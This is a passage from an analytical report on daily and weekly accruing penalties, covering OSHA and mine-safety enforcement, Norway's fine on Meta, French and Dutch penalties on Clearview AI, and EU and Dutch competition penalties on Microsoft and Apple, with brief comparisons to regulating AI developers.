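| Failure to abate | $16,550 a day after the deadline, generally for 30 days at most |
| Repeat | $165,514 |
| Willful | $165,514, with a minimum of $11,823 |

A willful violation is one that an employer commits knowingly or with plain indifference to the law. For repeat violations, OSHA multiplies the starting penalty. An employer with up to 250 workers pays double for the first repetition and five times as much for the second, and the local director can raise the multiple to ten. For a larger employer, the multiples are five and ten. If a larger employer's hazard is rated most serious, the penalty starts at $16,550 and reaches $165,500 by the second repetition. That is within $14 of the legal maximum, so the penalty can barely increase for later repetitions.

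OSHA can also take 15% off the original penalty if an employer makes a permanent repair within days of the inspection. The discount does not apply to the most serious hazards, where quick repair matters most.

### The price of a guard and the 30-day limit

Suppose a guard for the press costs $6,000 and slows the work enough to cost the shop $25,000 a year. The original penalty of $3,972 is less than the price of the guard. The accumulated daily charges exceed that price on the second day and stop after 30 days, at $148,950.

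The shop gains about $25,500 by leaving the press unguarded for a year, including the return on the $6,000 it has not yet spent. This is worthwhile only if the chance of a follow-up inspection is below about 17%. The 30-day limit therefore does little to weaken the shop's incentive to fix the hazard in this example. Its decision depends much more on whether it expects a follow-up inspection.

The limit matters more for expensive repairs. A company with more than 250 employees gets no discount for size, so its charge for one uncorrected hazard normally stops at $496,500. If fixing bad air requires a $2 million ventilation system, the company could save $1.5 million by paying the whole charge instead of buying the system. The €10 million cap in the AI developer example has the same weakness.

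The 30-day limit is OSHA's own practice, and the agency has several ways to get around it. A local director who thinks a larger penalty is necessary can use a special procedure for egregious cases, with approval from the head of the agency and the department's lawyers. OSHA can also allow a reasonable time for repair, inspect again, and issue a second notification with further daily penalties. If an employer flagrantly disregards a citation, the agency can ask a federal appeals court to enforce it. Each of these options requires officials to take further action, whereas a daily penalty without a limit would keep growing automatically.

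The daily penalty rarely applies to trenches, which kill construction workers when the walls collapse. A contractor may fill in a trench within a week, before the 15 working days for contesting the citation have passed. OSHA can treat the end of the job as correcting the hazard, unless the citation concerned the contractor's general practices. The incentive to make trenches safe therefore has to come from penalties for repeat violations.

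A contractor with 40 employees that digs 30 trenches a year might save $1,500 on each, or $45,000 a year, by not renting a protective steel box. If OSHA has never inspected the contractor before, the first citation for a hazard with OSHA's highest rating costs $9,268. The first repeat violation costs $27,804 and the second $69,510, both including a 20% surcharge that OSHA can add for a record of serious violations. Even if OSHA caught the contractor every year, only the third penalty would exceed a year's savings.

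### How a contest moves the deadline

An employer can also put off the daily charge by contesting the citation. If it disputes the violation or the deadline, the repair period starts only when a final order ends the case. A shop with 30 days to install a guard still has 30 days after losing a two-year case, and owes no daily charge for those two years. If an employer disputes only the size of the penalty, the original deadline stands. The statute postpones the repair period only if the employer contests in good faith and not solely for delay, but it is hard to prove that delay was the only motive.

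The shop with the press gains about $51,000, minus its legal fees, by going two years without a guard. Congress could have let the daily penalty accrue during a contest, although the Constitution limits how heavily a law may penalise a firm for going to court.

Contests have become slower. A judge at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of OSHA, hears them first, and the Commission's three members can then review the decision. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) reports that the judges took less than 18 months per case in 2015 and now take more than two years, even though their caseload has fallen by more than half. The outlet had earlier reported that a worker died at a poultry plant while the company was appealing a fine over a previous death. This illustrates the danger of postponing repairs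 until a case ends, although the order of events does not prove that a prompt repair would have saved the second worker.

The Commission had no members for several months in 2025. The Senate confirmed one in October, but National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025) explains that the Commission needs two members to issue decisions. A single member can still call a judge's decision in for review, and that decision then does not become final until the Commission rules. Some of the 31 cases pending in autumn 2025 dated back to 2017. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026) lists 36 cases at the start of that month and the same 36 at the end.

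### Mines, where inspectors can stop the work

Mine inspectors have more power than OSHA inspectors. An OSHA inspector who finds workers in imminent danger needs a court order to remove them if the employer refuses. An inspector from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) who finds a violation sets a deadline for fixing it. If the operator misses the deadline without good reason, the inspector can issue a withdrawal order, which keeps miners out of the affected area, or the whole mine if necessary, until the operator corrects the hazard. The operator must fix the violation even while contesting the citation.

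An operator under a withdrawal order loses the output of the closed area for as long as the hazard remains. The order is in effect an accruing penalty that rises with the value of that output. The regulator does not need to estimate the operator's gain from delay, because the order removes that gain.

The Department of Labor inspector general's 2019 audit, *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine Operations*, found that mine operators had corrected 99% of all violations from 2000 to 2017, including many for which they had not fully paid the penalty. That figure does not show how quickly they made the corrections. The inspector general's later audit, *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued Terminated Modified and Vacated*, recommended regular reviews of whether inspectors were closing violations by the due date and using withdrawal orders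 effectively.

Correcting a hazard also did not keep it from coming back. More than 70% of operators with a severe violation had severe violations again during the 18 years. *Mine Safety* (2012), a law-review article on the aftermath of a 2010 explosion that killed 29 miners in West Virginia, describes many operators as choosing to accept citations and penalties instead of following MSHA's safety directives. Both findings can be true if operators fix the hazard the inspector found but continue the practices that produced it. An AI developer could similarly block the prompts cited in a complaint without fixing the underlying flaw.

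### Mines that did not pay

NPR and the trade publication Mine Safety and Health News examined 20 years of federal records for GBH's *Coal mines keep operating despite injuries violations and millions in fines* (2014). They found that 2,700 mine owners, about 7% of the industry, had not paid nearly $70 million in penalties. Mines with overdue penalties had injury rates 50% higher than mines that paid. While behind on payment, they reported almost 4,000 injuries, including 25 deaths, and committed more than 130,000 violations.

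One of the owners, Ralph Napier Sr., had co-owned a Kentucky mine where an explosion killed five men in 2006. The company that ran it still owed $500,000 for that disaster, and eight other mines he controlled owed $2.4 million. Those mines produced more than $89 million worth of coal while their penalties were overdue. MSHA once closed one of them over dangerous violations. It reopened six days later, and the fines for those violations were still unpaid in 2014. The closure got a response within a week, whereas fines had gone unanswered for years, but the mine later had more violations.

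The NPR investigation led to the inspector general's audit, according to MPR News' *Mines no safer despite $1 billion in fines, federal audit says* (2019), but the auditors reached a different conclusion. They found no correlation between the share of penalties an operator had paid and its average number of fatal or disabling accidents. Operators that had paid more than 99% of their penalties, but not all, had the highest average. Severe violations recurred at 73% of the operators that paid and 77% of those that did not.

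The two sets of findings can be reconciled because they measure different things. NPR compared injury rates at individual mines while they were behind on penalties. The auditors counted accidents per company over 18 years, without adjusting for the number of miners. Large companies have more accidents because they employ more people, and with hundreds of penalties to pay, they are likely to have one or two outstanding. That would put them in the group with the highest average number of accidents.

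NPR's comparison is therefore the better guide to whether mines in arrears were more dangerous, but it cannot show that unpaid fines were the cause. A mine that is short of money may both spend less on safety and leave fines unpaid. The auditors' figures on recurrence also do not show whether penalties are a deterrent, because every operator in them had received a penalty and there was no unpenalized group for comparison.

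MSHA responded to the investigation within two weeks. Michigan Public's *Regulators Take Action Against Delinquent Mines* (2015) reports that the agency cited a Tennessee coal mine for $30,000 in overdue penalties, gave the owner two weeks to pay and then shut the mine. Managers agreed to a payment plan within 40 minutes. MSHA had treated the unpaid fine as a separate violation, which the operator could correct by paying. Mine-safety law does not clearly allow this, and bills to authorise it failed in 2015 and 2017.

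The agency nevertheless used the method more often from 2018. In October of that year, MSHA (2018) reported 12 withdrawal orders for unpaid fines and said that all but two of the mines had reopened. The Department of Labor OIG counted 15 such orders in 2018 and three in 2019. Eight of those 18 operators had no uncorrected safety violations when MSHA closed their mines, so those orders could help collect fines but could not get a hazard fixed. The OIG also found that about 4,000 operators with unpaid penalties could still open new mines. An operator could also make collection much harder by selling its business, and an accruing penalty has little force against a company whose owners can abandon it and start another.

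The system has since lost staff. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired a member of the separate commission that hears mine-safety disputes and dismissed dozens of its employees. This put the commission on course to lose its quorum in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report from groups that campaign for miners, also describes understaffing and funding cuts at MSHA. A shortage of inspectors would affect both penalties and repairs, but a backlog of disputes should delay penalties more, because mine operators must correct hazards even while a dispute is pending.

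### Evidence from inspections

The best evidence that workplace enforcement prevents injuries comes from California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible ones that the agency had not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or drove firms out of business.

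Random selection makes this result much stronger than a comparison of workplaces that inspectors chose because they looked dangerous. But an inspection brings advice, attention from managers, a possible citation with a deadline, and the threat of a daily charge, and the experiment could not separate their effects.

Other studies have compared inspections with and without penalties. *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates* (Haviland et al., 2012) examined Pennsylvania factories from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19–24% a year over the following two years, while inspections without penalties had no detectable effect. The study also found no effect at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees. An earlier paper, *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005),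 found that the effect of an inspection with a penalty shrank from 19% in 1979–85 to 11% in 1987–91 and to a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98.

Most of these penalties were small compared with the cost of running a factory, so the money alone probably doesn't explain the larger estimates. Inspectors also impose penalties where they find violations, so the penalised factories had more to fix. Some of the difference may come from the repairs that a citation requires, with or without a fine.

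None of these studies isolates the effect of the daily charge, because employers in both groups of each comparison faced the same charge if they ignored a final order. No other study appears to isolate it either. A researcher would need to vary the charge or the chance of the return visit it depends on. OSHA could vary the chance of a visit by choosing at random which certified repairs to check.

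### The Severe Violator Enforcement Program

Since June 2010, OSHA's Severe Violator Enforcement Program has made return visits much more likely for some of the worst offenders, those with certain willful, repeat or failure-to-abate violations. OSHA normally inspects these employers again even if they have already proved they fixed the hazard. The inspector checks for both the original hazard and similar violations, which can catch hazards that return after a repair. OSHA can also withhold the usual discounts on their penalties.

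The programme resembles the strict group in Harrington's model, but its terms of release differ. Until 2022, employers became eligible to leave three years after the final order, so delaying repairs did not keep them in the programme longer. OSHA then changed the rule so that the three years start when the repairs are complete. Each month of delay now adds a month in the programme, and unlike the daily charge, this does not stop after 30 days.

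There is little evidence on whether the programme works. Employers enter it because of unusually bad violations, so their records might improve afterwards even if the programme had no effect. A convincing evaluation would compare employers that just met the criteria with those that narrowly missed them, but nobody appears to have published one. Construction firms would be hard to include because the site has often closed by the time an inspector returns.

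## Daily fines in data protection: Meta in Norway and Clearview AI

The employers and mine owners in the American cases had premises in the country that penalised them, so inspectors could visit and courts could seize property. European data protection authorities often deal with companies that run their services from abroad. Norway used a daily fine against Meta in 2023, and France and the Netherlands used similar penalties against Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. Meta changed its service but in the end owed Norway nothing. Clearview owes millions and did not send the French authority any proof that it had changed anything.

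### What European law leaves to each country

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about people, and it applies in Norway through the country's agreement with the EU. An authority can order a company to stop an unlawful use of data. If the company ignores the order, the authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. This is a one-off fine for past disobedience, and the GDPR does not provide for daily fines.

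Countries can add one themselves. A consultation paper from Norway's Justice Ministry, Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet's *Forslag til endringer i personopplysningsloven* (2026), explains that states choose their own procedures and enforcement rules unless European law says otherwise. Norway's Personal Data Act provides for a fine for each day after a missed deadline, and French law allows up to €100,000 a day. Dutch authorities can attach a penalty to an order under general administrative law. (Dutch courts can do the same in private lawsuits, as one in Amsterdam did over the chatbot Grok.)

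The GDPR also restricts which authority may act. When a company operates across Europe, the authority in the country of its main European office leads the case, which for Meta means Ireland. Another country's authority can act alone only in urgent cases, on its own territory, and for at most three months.

### The order against Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes most of its money from advertising, much of which it targets by tracking what each user does online (behavioural advertising). The GDPR requires a legal basis for this use of personal data, and Meta at first relied on its contract with its users. EDPB (2025), a translation of a later decision in the case, traces the dispute to two Irish rulings against Meta on 31 December 2022, one on Facebook and one on Instagram. Meta then claimed a "legitimate interest" in using the data, but in July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice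 found that the advertising still broke the law.

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, used the urgency procedure ten days after that judgment. Its order of 14 July banned Meta's behavioural advertising in Norway for three months from 4 August, unless Meta could show that it complied. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the order covered advertising based on a contract or on legitimate interest. Meta could therefore keep running Facebook and Instagram in Norway, and could continue behavioural advertising if it obtained valid consent.

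Meta missed the deadline, and on 7 August Datatilsynet imposed a fine of NOK 1 million a day from 14 August. The Local's *Norway to fine Facebook owner Meta one million kroner a day* (2023) reports that Meta had said the week before that it intended to ask European users for consent. Datatilsynet's Tobias Judin welcomed this but pointed out that Meta was still using data unlawfully, and the regulator did not postpone the fine.

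Meta announced its plan before Datatilsynet imposed the daily fine, so the fine itself cannot have caused the plan. The threat of a fine may have helped, since Datatilsynet had warned of one in July. But the Court of Justice had by then rejected Meta's legal basis for the whole EU, which alone could explain the change of course. At most, the accruing fine could have made Meta carry out its plan sooner.

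### Twenty-three seconds of revenue

Meta's fine in Norway was worth $98,500 a day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* (2023). Meta's revenue in 2023 was about $135 billion, or $370 million a day, so it took the company about 23 seconds to bring in enough revenue to cover a day's fine.

That comparison understates the fine's strength, because the ban covered only Norway and complying would have cost Meta only Norwegian revenue. Meta had about four billion users worldwide in 2023 and earned an average of about $34 from each. If four million Norwegians used its services and brought in the average amount, Meta earned about $370,000 a day in Norway, and the fine took a little over a quarter of it. Delay would then have lost Meta money only if switching to other advertising reduced its Norwegian revenue by less than that share. Norwegians are probably worth more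 to advertisers than the average user, so the fine probably took a smaller share than this estimate.

The total fine was also limited from the start, because an urgent measure under the GDPR lasts three months at most. The fine could run only from 14 August to 3 November, which is 82 days, or NOK 82 million. The law firm DAC Beachcroft (2023) put that at about €7 million. Meta had already received a €390 million fine that year for illegal personalised advertising, according to TNW's *Norway fines Meta 1 MILLION crowns per day over data harvesting* (2023). Norway's maximum total was less than 2% of that.

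A wider ban would have cost Meta far more. In September 2023 Datatilsynet said it would refer the case to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national authorities. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU/Norway* (2023) noted that the referral could make the measure permanent and extend it to the EU. On 27 October the EDPB told the Irish authority to ban the practice throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

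Three days later Meta announced an ad-free paid subscription for European users, who from November could either pay or consent to behavioural advertising. By then the Norwegian fine had almost expired, so it had not made Meta change its practices quickly. But the order it enforced had given Datatilsynet a case to take to the EDPB, and Norway's temporary ban became a permanent one covering some 30 countries. Unlike the penalties in the earlier sections, the daily fine stayed at the same rate, and the pressure on Meta grew because a larger market was at stake.

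### How the fine fell

Meta had asked the Oslo District Court for a temporary injunction, arguing that Datatilsynet had not given it prior notice and had no legal grounds for treating the matter as urgent. The court rejected those arguments on 6 September 2023, and Digital Policy Alert's *Norway*, a timeline of the case, records that Meta appealed on 25 October. The fine continued to accrue while Meta challenged it, as a regulator would want, but the court's decision did not finally settle whether Norwegian law allowed the fine.

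That question went to Personvernnemnda, the Norwegian appeals board for privacy cases. Meta had also tried to appeal against the ban, but Norwegian law does not let the board hear appeals against decisions that Datatilsynet makes under the GDPR's rules for cross-border cases. The board could hear the appeal against the daily fine because Datatilsynet had imposed it under section 29 of the Norwegian Personal Data Act.

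On 20 June 2024 the board annulled it. Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), the board's annual report, explains why. The board read section 29 as applying only to orders in purely domestic cases. It found nothing in the act's preparatory papers to suggest that the ministry meant to allow daily fines for urgent cross-border orders. If the ministry had meant that, the board would have expected it to explain who could hear an appeal. The board also relied on the principle that the state needs a clear legal basis to impose burdens on anyone.

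Meta therefore owed nothing for the 82 days. The board later awarded Meta's Irish company and Facebook Norway NOK 1,911,936 each in legal costs, a combined sum equal to almost four days of the fine. The advertising ban remained in force, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The fine may have been a weak incentive even while it was accruing, because Meta's lawyers could have anticipated the board's reading of section 29. If they thought the fine had an even chance of being upheld, its expected cost was only NOK 500,000 a day. An authority that wants to use an accruing penalty against a large company needs to know beforehand that it has the legal power to do so, because the company has good reason to challenge that power.

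In November 2024, Datatilsynet (2024) asked the Justice Ministry to change the law. It wrote that it had no coercive means left in cross-border cases and that one-off fines could not replace daily ones because they were less suited to making a company comply. It also objected that it could now put more pressure on a business that operated only in Norway than on an international one.

The appeals board had said that when it reviews a daily fine, it can review every aspect of the case, including the order the fine is meant to enforce. Datatilsynet also warned that a company that cannot appeal against a European order could then get it re-examined by appealing against the fine. Datatilsynet therefore wanted the law to exclude such appeals to the board, which would leave challenges to the courts.

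Datatilsynet can still impose daily fines in domestic cases. When Datatilsynet (2025) asked municipalities to return a form by 20 February 2026, it reminded them that it could fine them for each day they were late. It can therefore impose daily fines on a municipality over a late form, but it cannot impose them on Meta. This gap affects many cases, since Datatilsynet takes part in roughly 400 new cross-border cases a year, according to the ministry's consultation paper.

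That paper, from June 2026, proposes adopting new EU rules on handling cross-border cases and does not mention daily fines. Under the new rules, which apply in the EU from April 2027, the lead authority normally has 15 months to draft a decision and can extend that by 12 months. If it misses the extended deadline, another authority that has warned of a need to act can take provisional measures on its own territory. Norway may therefore get more opportunities to issue temporary bans but still have no daily fine to enforce them. The paper concerns only the new EU rules, so it does not rule out the change that Datatilsynet requested.

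### Repair or a new dispute

Whether Meta fixed the violation depends on how one defines the violation. If it was using people's data on the basis of a contract or legitimate interest, Meta ended it by adopting the consent-or-pay model, which relies on consent. If it was tracking people who had no real choice, it may have continued, because someone who can't or won't pay for a subscription has to accept the tracking or leave.

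The new model immediately raised further legal problems, which DLA Piper (2023) described for Norwegian clients at the end of that year. In April 2024 the EDPB issued an opinion, partly at Datatilsynet's request, that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between tracking and a fee. Meta later added a third option. According to a Datatilsynet announcement reported in iubenda's *DPO Newsletter*, users would be able to use Facebook and Instagram for free with advertising based on less personal data. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the earlier two-way choice, under a separate law on large digital platforms.

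So the order got Meta to replace one contested practice with another, and Meta offered an option closer to what the privacy authorities wanted only after further pressure. The Norwegian fine could not have forced that last step even if it had been lawful, because it enforced an order about two particular legal bases. When an order defines a violation by the method used, the company can comply by changing the method. Once Meta switched to consent, Datatilsynet would therefore have needed a new order before it could fine Meta further.

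### Clearview and the French daily penalty

Clearview AI collects photographs of people from websites and social media without asking them, converts each face into a numerical description, and stores the result. A police force can upload a picture of an unknown person, and the software looks for matching faces. JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) reported that the database held more than 30 billion images.

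On 17 October 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Clearview €20 million. It also ordered the company to stop collecting and using data about people in France without a legal basis, and to delete the data it already held after answering any requests from people to see theirs. Clearview had two months to comply and prove it, after which CNIL could charge €100,000 for each day of delay, as IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* confirms. That was the highest rate French law permitted.

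Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and on 13 April 2023 CNIL's sanctions committee found that it had not complied and demanded €5.2 million, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition*. The official summary shows that this was a penalty for disobeying the order, so it belongs with the other accruing penalties here. SecurityWeek and Fortune (2024) mistakenly described it as a penalty for not paying the original fine.

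The sum equals 52 days at the full rate. If the two months ran from the date of the decision, they ended on 17 December, 117 days before the committee met, and the charge for all 117 days would have been €11.7 million. Either the deadline ran from a later date, such as the day Clearview received the order, or the committee charged for only part of the delay. Either way, the committee had to take a second decision before Clearview owed anything under the daily penalty, so a French daily penalty, like OSHA's daily charge, needs continued attention from officials.

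### The Dutch orders

The Dutch authority then imposed a larger fine but set a lower ceiling on further penalties. In a decision dated 16 May 2024 and announced that September, it fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) explains that these orders in effect require the company to stop its current operations in the EU. Clearview faces a penalty for each order it disobeys, up to a total of €5.1 million for all four.

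The €5.1 million cap is a sixth of the fine. A company that ignores the fine has little reason to worry about this smaller sum, though one that pays the fine might still care about it. Once the penalties reach the cap, the Dutch authority would have to issue a new order or a new fine.

JURIST reports that Clearview lost the right to appeal because it did not object to the decision in time. A company that expects never to pay a fine gains little from an appeal, and taking part in the proceedings might weaken its argument that European law does not apply to it.

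There is little evidence on whether Clearview has paid. France's €20 million fine was unpaid in May 2023, according to SecurityWeek. The only account of whether the Dutch fine was paid is an August 2025 update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (Werner, 2024), on the website of a company that audits AI systems. It reports that Clearview had not paid by mid-2025 and that the additional penalty was accruing. The French and Dutch claims total €55.7 million, or €60.8 million if the Dutch penalties reach their cap, and there is no public sign that either country has collected any of it.

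European faces very probably remain in the database. Clearview gave CNIL no proof of deletion, and a year and a half after the French order, the Dutch authority issued its own orders against violations it described as ongoing, according to the EDPB's summary. Even a willing company would find it hard to prove full compliance, because a photograph from the internet often doesn't show where its subject lives. An inspector can see whether a factory press has a guard, but to check Clearview's database, an authority would need access to it and an agreed way of deciding which faces belong to people in France.

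### Finding something to seize

If a company refuses to pay a fine, the government needs assets to seize, such as a bank account, an office, or money that local customers owe the company. If the company has no such assets in the country, the government needs help from a foreign court. American courts are unlikely to help, because most American states follow a uniform law on recognising foreign money judgments that excludes fines and penalties.

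Clearview says it has no place of business or customers in the EU. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that the company's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and "unenforceable". A court might well reject the argument that Clearview is outside the GDPR's reach, because the law can apply to a foreign company that monitors people's behaviour in Europe. But the prediction that the decision can't be enforced has held up so far. If the chance of collection is 1%, a penalty of €100,000 a day has an expected cost of €1,000 a day, and raising the penalty tenfold would increase that to only €10,000.

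Unlike Clearview, Meta had a Norwegian subsidiary, a European headquarters in Ireland, and daily revenue from advertisers across Europe. It could not escape European law without giving up one of its largest markets. Clearview had no European sales to protect, and deleting European faces would have made its product less useful to American police looking for a foreign suspect.

Action by other authorities put more pressure on Meta than on Clearview. Each decision against Meta made it more likely that other authorities would follow with penalties they could collect. That pressure continues, and in November 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million over access to the photo galleries of Android users, according to ABC Nyheter's *Meta får bot på over 800 millioner euro i Italia* (2026). This is more than 100 times what Norway's daily fine could have reached. Italy, Greece and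 Britain have also fined Clearview, but nobody can collect these fines or the French one, so the additional fines put no more pressure on the company.

Two companies are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Meta could also comply on paper just by asking for consent, whereas Clearview would have had to shrink its database. Even if France had been able to seize Clearview's assets, the company might have paid for a while before deleting anything. But the cases suggest which AI developers a European daily penalty could influence. A developer that sells subscriptions in Europe is in much the same position as Meta, while one that puts its model online for anyone to download, with no European office or paying customers, is closer to Clearview.

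### Pressure by other routes

Since the Dutch authority could not easily reach Clearview, it warned Dutch organisations that using the company's services is illegal, as Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach* reports. This can keep Clearview out of the Dutch market, but the company loses nothing if, as it says, it has no Dutch customers. The authority also said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. They may be easier to reach than the company if they travel to Europe or own property there.

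In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb took that idea further by filing a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Criminal law can expose managers to arrest when they travel, which a fine on the company cannot do. In the same month a British appeal tribunal ruled that the country's data protection law can apply to Clearview, reversing an earlier decision that had overturned a £7.5 million fine. The ruling removed one of Clearview's legal arguments, but Britain still has to find company assets to collect any fine.

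Clearview has made concessions where courts had power over it. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its main database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement of another case, in which people whose faces were in the database received a 23% stake in the company because it could not afford to pay them in cash. The stake is worth more if the company does well, so it compensates people for the use of their faces without giving Clearview a reason to delete the images.

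## Weekly and daily penalties on Apple and Microsoft

Unlike Clearview, Apple and Microsoft had too much business in Europe to leave a penalty unpaid, and both could easily afford to pay. Competition authorities ordered each company to open part of its business to others and penalized it for failing to comply. Apple owed €5 million a week in early 2022, and Microsoft faced rates of up to €3 million a day between 2005 and 2007. Apple made the changes after five months and Microsoft after 22, but how much the penalties contributed is debatable in both cases.

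### Apple's four proposals

Apple required dating apps on iPhones to use its payment system for subscriptions and extras sold in the app, and barred them from telling customers about other ways to pay. In August 2021 the Dutch competition authority, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), ruled that this was an abuse of Apple's dominant position. Its order, published that December, gave Apple two months to change its terms. If Apple missed the deadline, it would owe €5 million a week, up to €50 million.

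Apple asked a court to suspend the order. The judge suspended the part about Apple's commission and let the rest stand. The judge also moved the deadline to 15 January 2022 because of the holidays, according to *Apple adjusts payment conditions avoiding new penalties* (2022), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Apple then made four proposals.

| Apple's proposal | ACM's reply | Total penalty by then |
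|---|---|---|
| 15 January: developers can express an interest in using another payment system | ACM, 24 January: developers still can't use one, and Apple seems to make them choose between another system inside the app and a link to one outside | €5 million |
| By mid-February: developers can use another system if they build a new app for it | ACM, 14 February: this adds costs for developers, and customers would have to delete the old app and install the new one | €20 million |
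| 27 March: developers can use their existing app | ACM, 2 May: better, but some conditions are still unreasonable | €50 million |
| 10 June: developers can use either option or both, with looser rules on design and payment companies | ACM, 11 June: Apple complies | €50 million |

Apple could be charged for at most ten weeks. Counting from 15 January, the tenth week ended on 26 March. Apple made its third proposal the next day. It took another 11 weeks to comply and incurred no penalty for those weeks.

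The weekly charge therefore can't have prompted the final changes. The threat of a second order with higher penalties is a more likely reason. ACM had warned in March that it might impose one, and was drafting it by 2 May, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's dutch dating app proposals still fail to please regulator*. ACM admitted then that the first order had not had the desired result. Six weeks later, in June, it announced that it had forced the changes by imposing the first order. ACM gave that order too much credit, although Apple did make some concessions while the weekly charge was accruing.

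MacRumors' *Dutch Regulator Now Happy With Apple's Rules Surrounding Dating Apps* (2022) reports that Apple said the new terms were not in the best interest of users' privacy or data security, and that it was continuing its appeal.

### Five hours of profit

Apple made a profit of about $99.8 billion in its 2022 financial year, or $273 million a day. The whole €50 million, about $55 million at the time, equaled about five hours of that profit.

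The penalty was, however, enormous relative to the Dutch market for dating apps. At its full commission of 30%, Apple would need €16.7 million of sales a week to earn the €5 million it was being fined. That is almost €870 million a year, or about €50 for every person in the Netherlands, and Dutch iPhone users surely spend far less than that on dating apps. The order as enforced didn't require Apple to lower its commission, so Apple stood to lose only part of this income by complying. If Apple had cared only about Dutch dating apps, it would have complied in January.

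Apple probably cared more about the precedent. Other developers and regulators were watching, and Simmons & Simmons expected Apple to fight to the highest court for that reason. Apple does not publish its worldwide commission income, but suppose it was $10 billion a year, which is probably too low. The Dutch penalty then equaled two days of commissions. If holding out protected even 1% of a year's commissions, Apple gained $100 million and paid $55 million. Meta's fine in Norway was small even by local standards. ACM, by contrast, set a rate well above Apple's local gain from delay, but it was still too low because delay also protected Apple's commissions in other countries.

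### The commission

In June 2025 the Rotterdam District Court upheld almost all of ACM's decision, and ACM confirmed that Apple would not get its €50 million back. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *A swipe at Apple's power*, Apple won on one point, because the court held that it had to allow either another payment system in the app or a link to one outside, but did not have to allow both. ACM had objected to that either-or choice in January 2022. The court still upheld the penalties because Apple had put other obstacles in the way, such as the separate app and messages suggesting that other payment methods might be less safe. If Apple's first proposal had let developers use one of the two options without such obstacles, ACM might have had to repay the money.

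The ruling also revived the part of the order about the commission, which was 30% for larger dating apps and 15% for smaller ones. Apple had six weeks to change it, or it would owe another €5 million a week, again up to €50 million. But Apple was already discussing its fees with the European Commission, and ACM did not want two sets of talks on the same subject, so it postponed the deadline to April 2026. In March 2026 ACM postponed it again, until six weeks after a higher court rules on Apple's appeal.

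ACM first ordered Apple to change the commission in August 2021. More than four and a half years later, Apple had not owed any weekly penalties for keeping it.

### Microsoft's documentation

Microsoft's dispute was about whether its fix was good enough. In March 2004 the European Commission found that the company had abused its dominance by withholding information that competitors needed to make their work group server software work properly with Windows computers. Work group servers let people in an office log in and share files and printers. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to provide "complete and accurate" specifications on reasonable terms. Microsoft asked the EU's lower court to suspend the order. The court refused in December 2004, and Microsoft handed over its first documentation the same month.

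To build a compatible server, a programmer needs a specification that lists the messages computers exchange and explains when to send each one, what the other computer will do in response, and how to recover if something fails. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10.11.2005 imposing a periodic penalty payment* (2005) reports that consultants and four interested companies couldn't find these explanations in Microsoft's documents. One company compared the documents to a "bag of nails and loose parts". The consultants mostly had to guess the order of messages from their names, for example that a "request" comes before a "reply", and some passages assumed knowledge of other Microsoft documents.

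The decision set a deadline of 15 December 2005, with a periodic penalty payment of up to €2 million a day after that. The law allowed up to 5% of Microsoft's average daily turnover, or €4.28 million. Microsoft was making a profit of about €26 million a day, so the maximum charge would take about 8% of it. (Apple's took about 0.3%.)

Microsoft maintained that it had supplied everything the 2004 decision required, and that its engineers had spent some 30,000 hours assembling more than 12,000 pages. But the Commission wanted documentation that a competitor could use, and those figures did not show whether Microsoft had provided it.

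In July 2006 the Commission found that the documentation was still incomplete on 20 June and charged Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days. The European Commission's press release *12 juli* (2006) explains that the Commission assigned most of the €2 million daily rate to the documentation because nobody could build a compatible server without it. The rest related to the price, and the Commission never charged Microsoft that part for those 187 days. The Commission also raised the maximum to €3 million a day from the end of July.

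Microsoft's *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006) said the issue was the clarity of the Commission's requirements rather than Microsoft's compliance. Microsoft complained that it had received a clear definition of the requirements only that April. It said it had since met six deadlines in a row and had more than 300 employees working around the clock to meet the seventh, 12 days after the fine. The Commission replied that its requirements had been specific from the start and had not changed.

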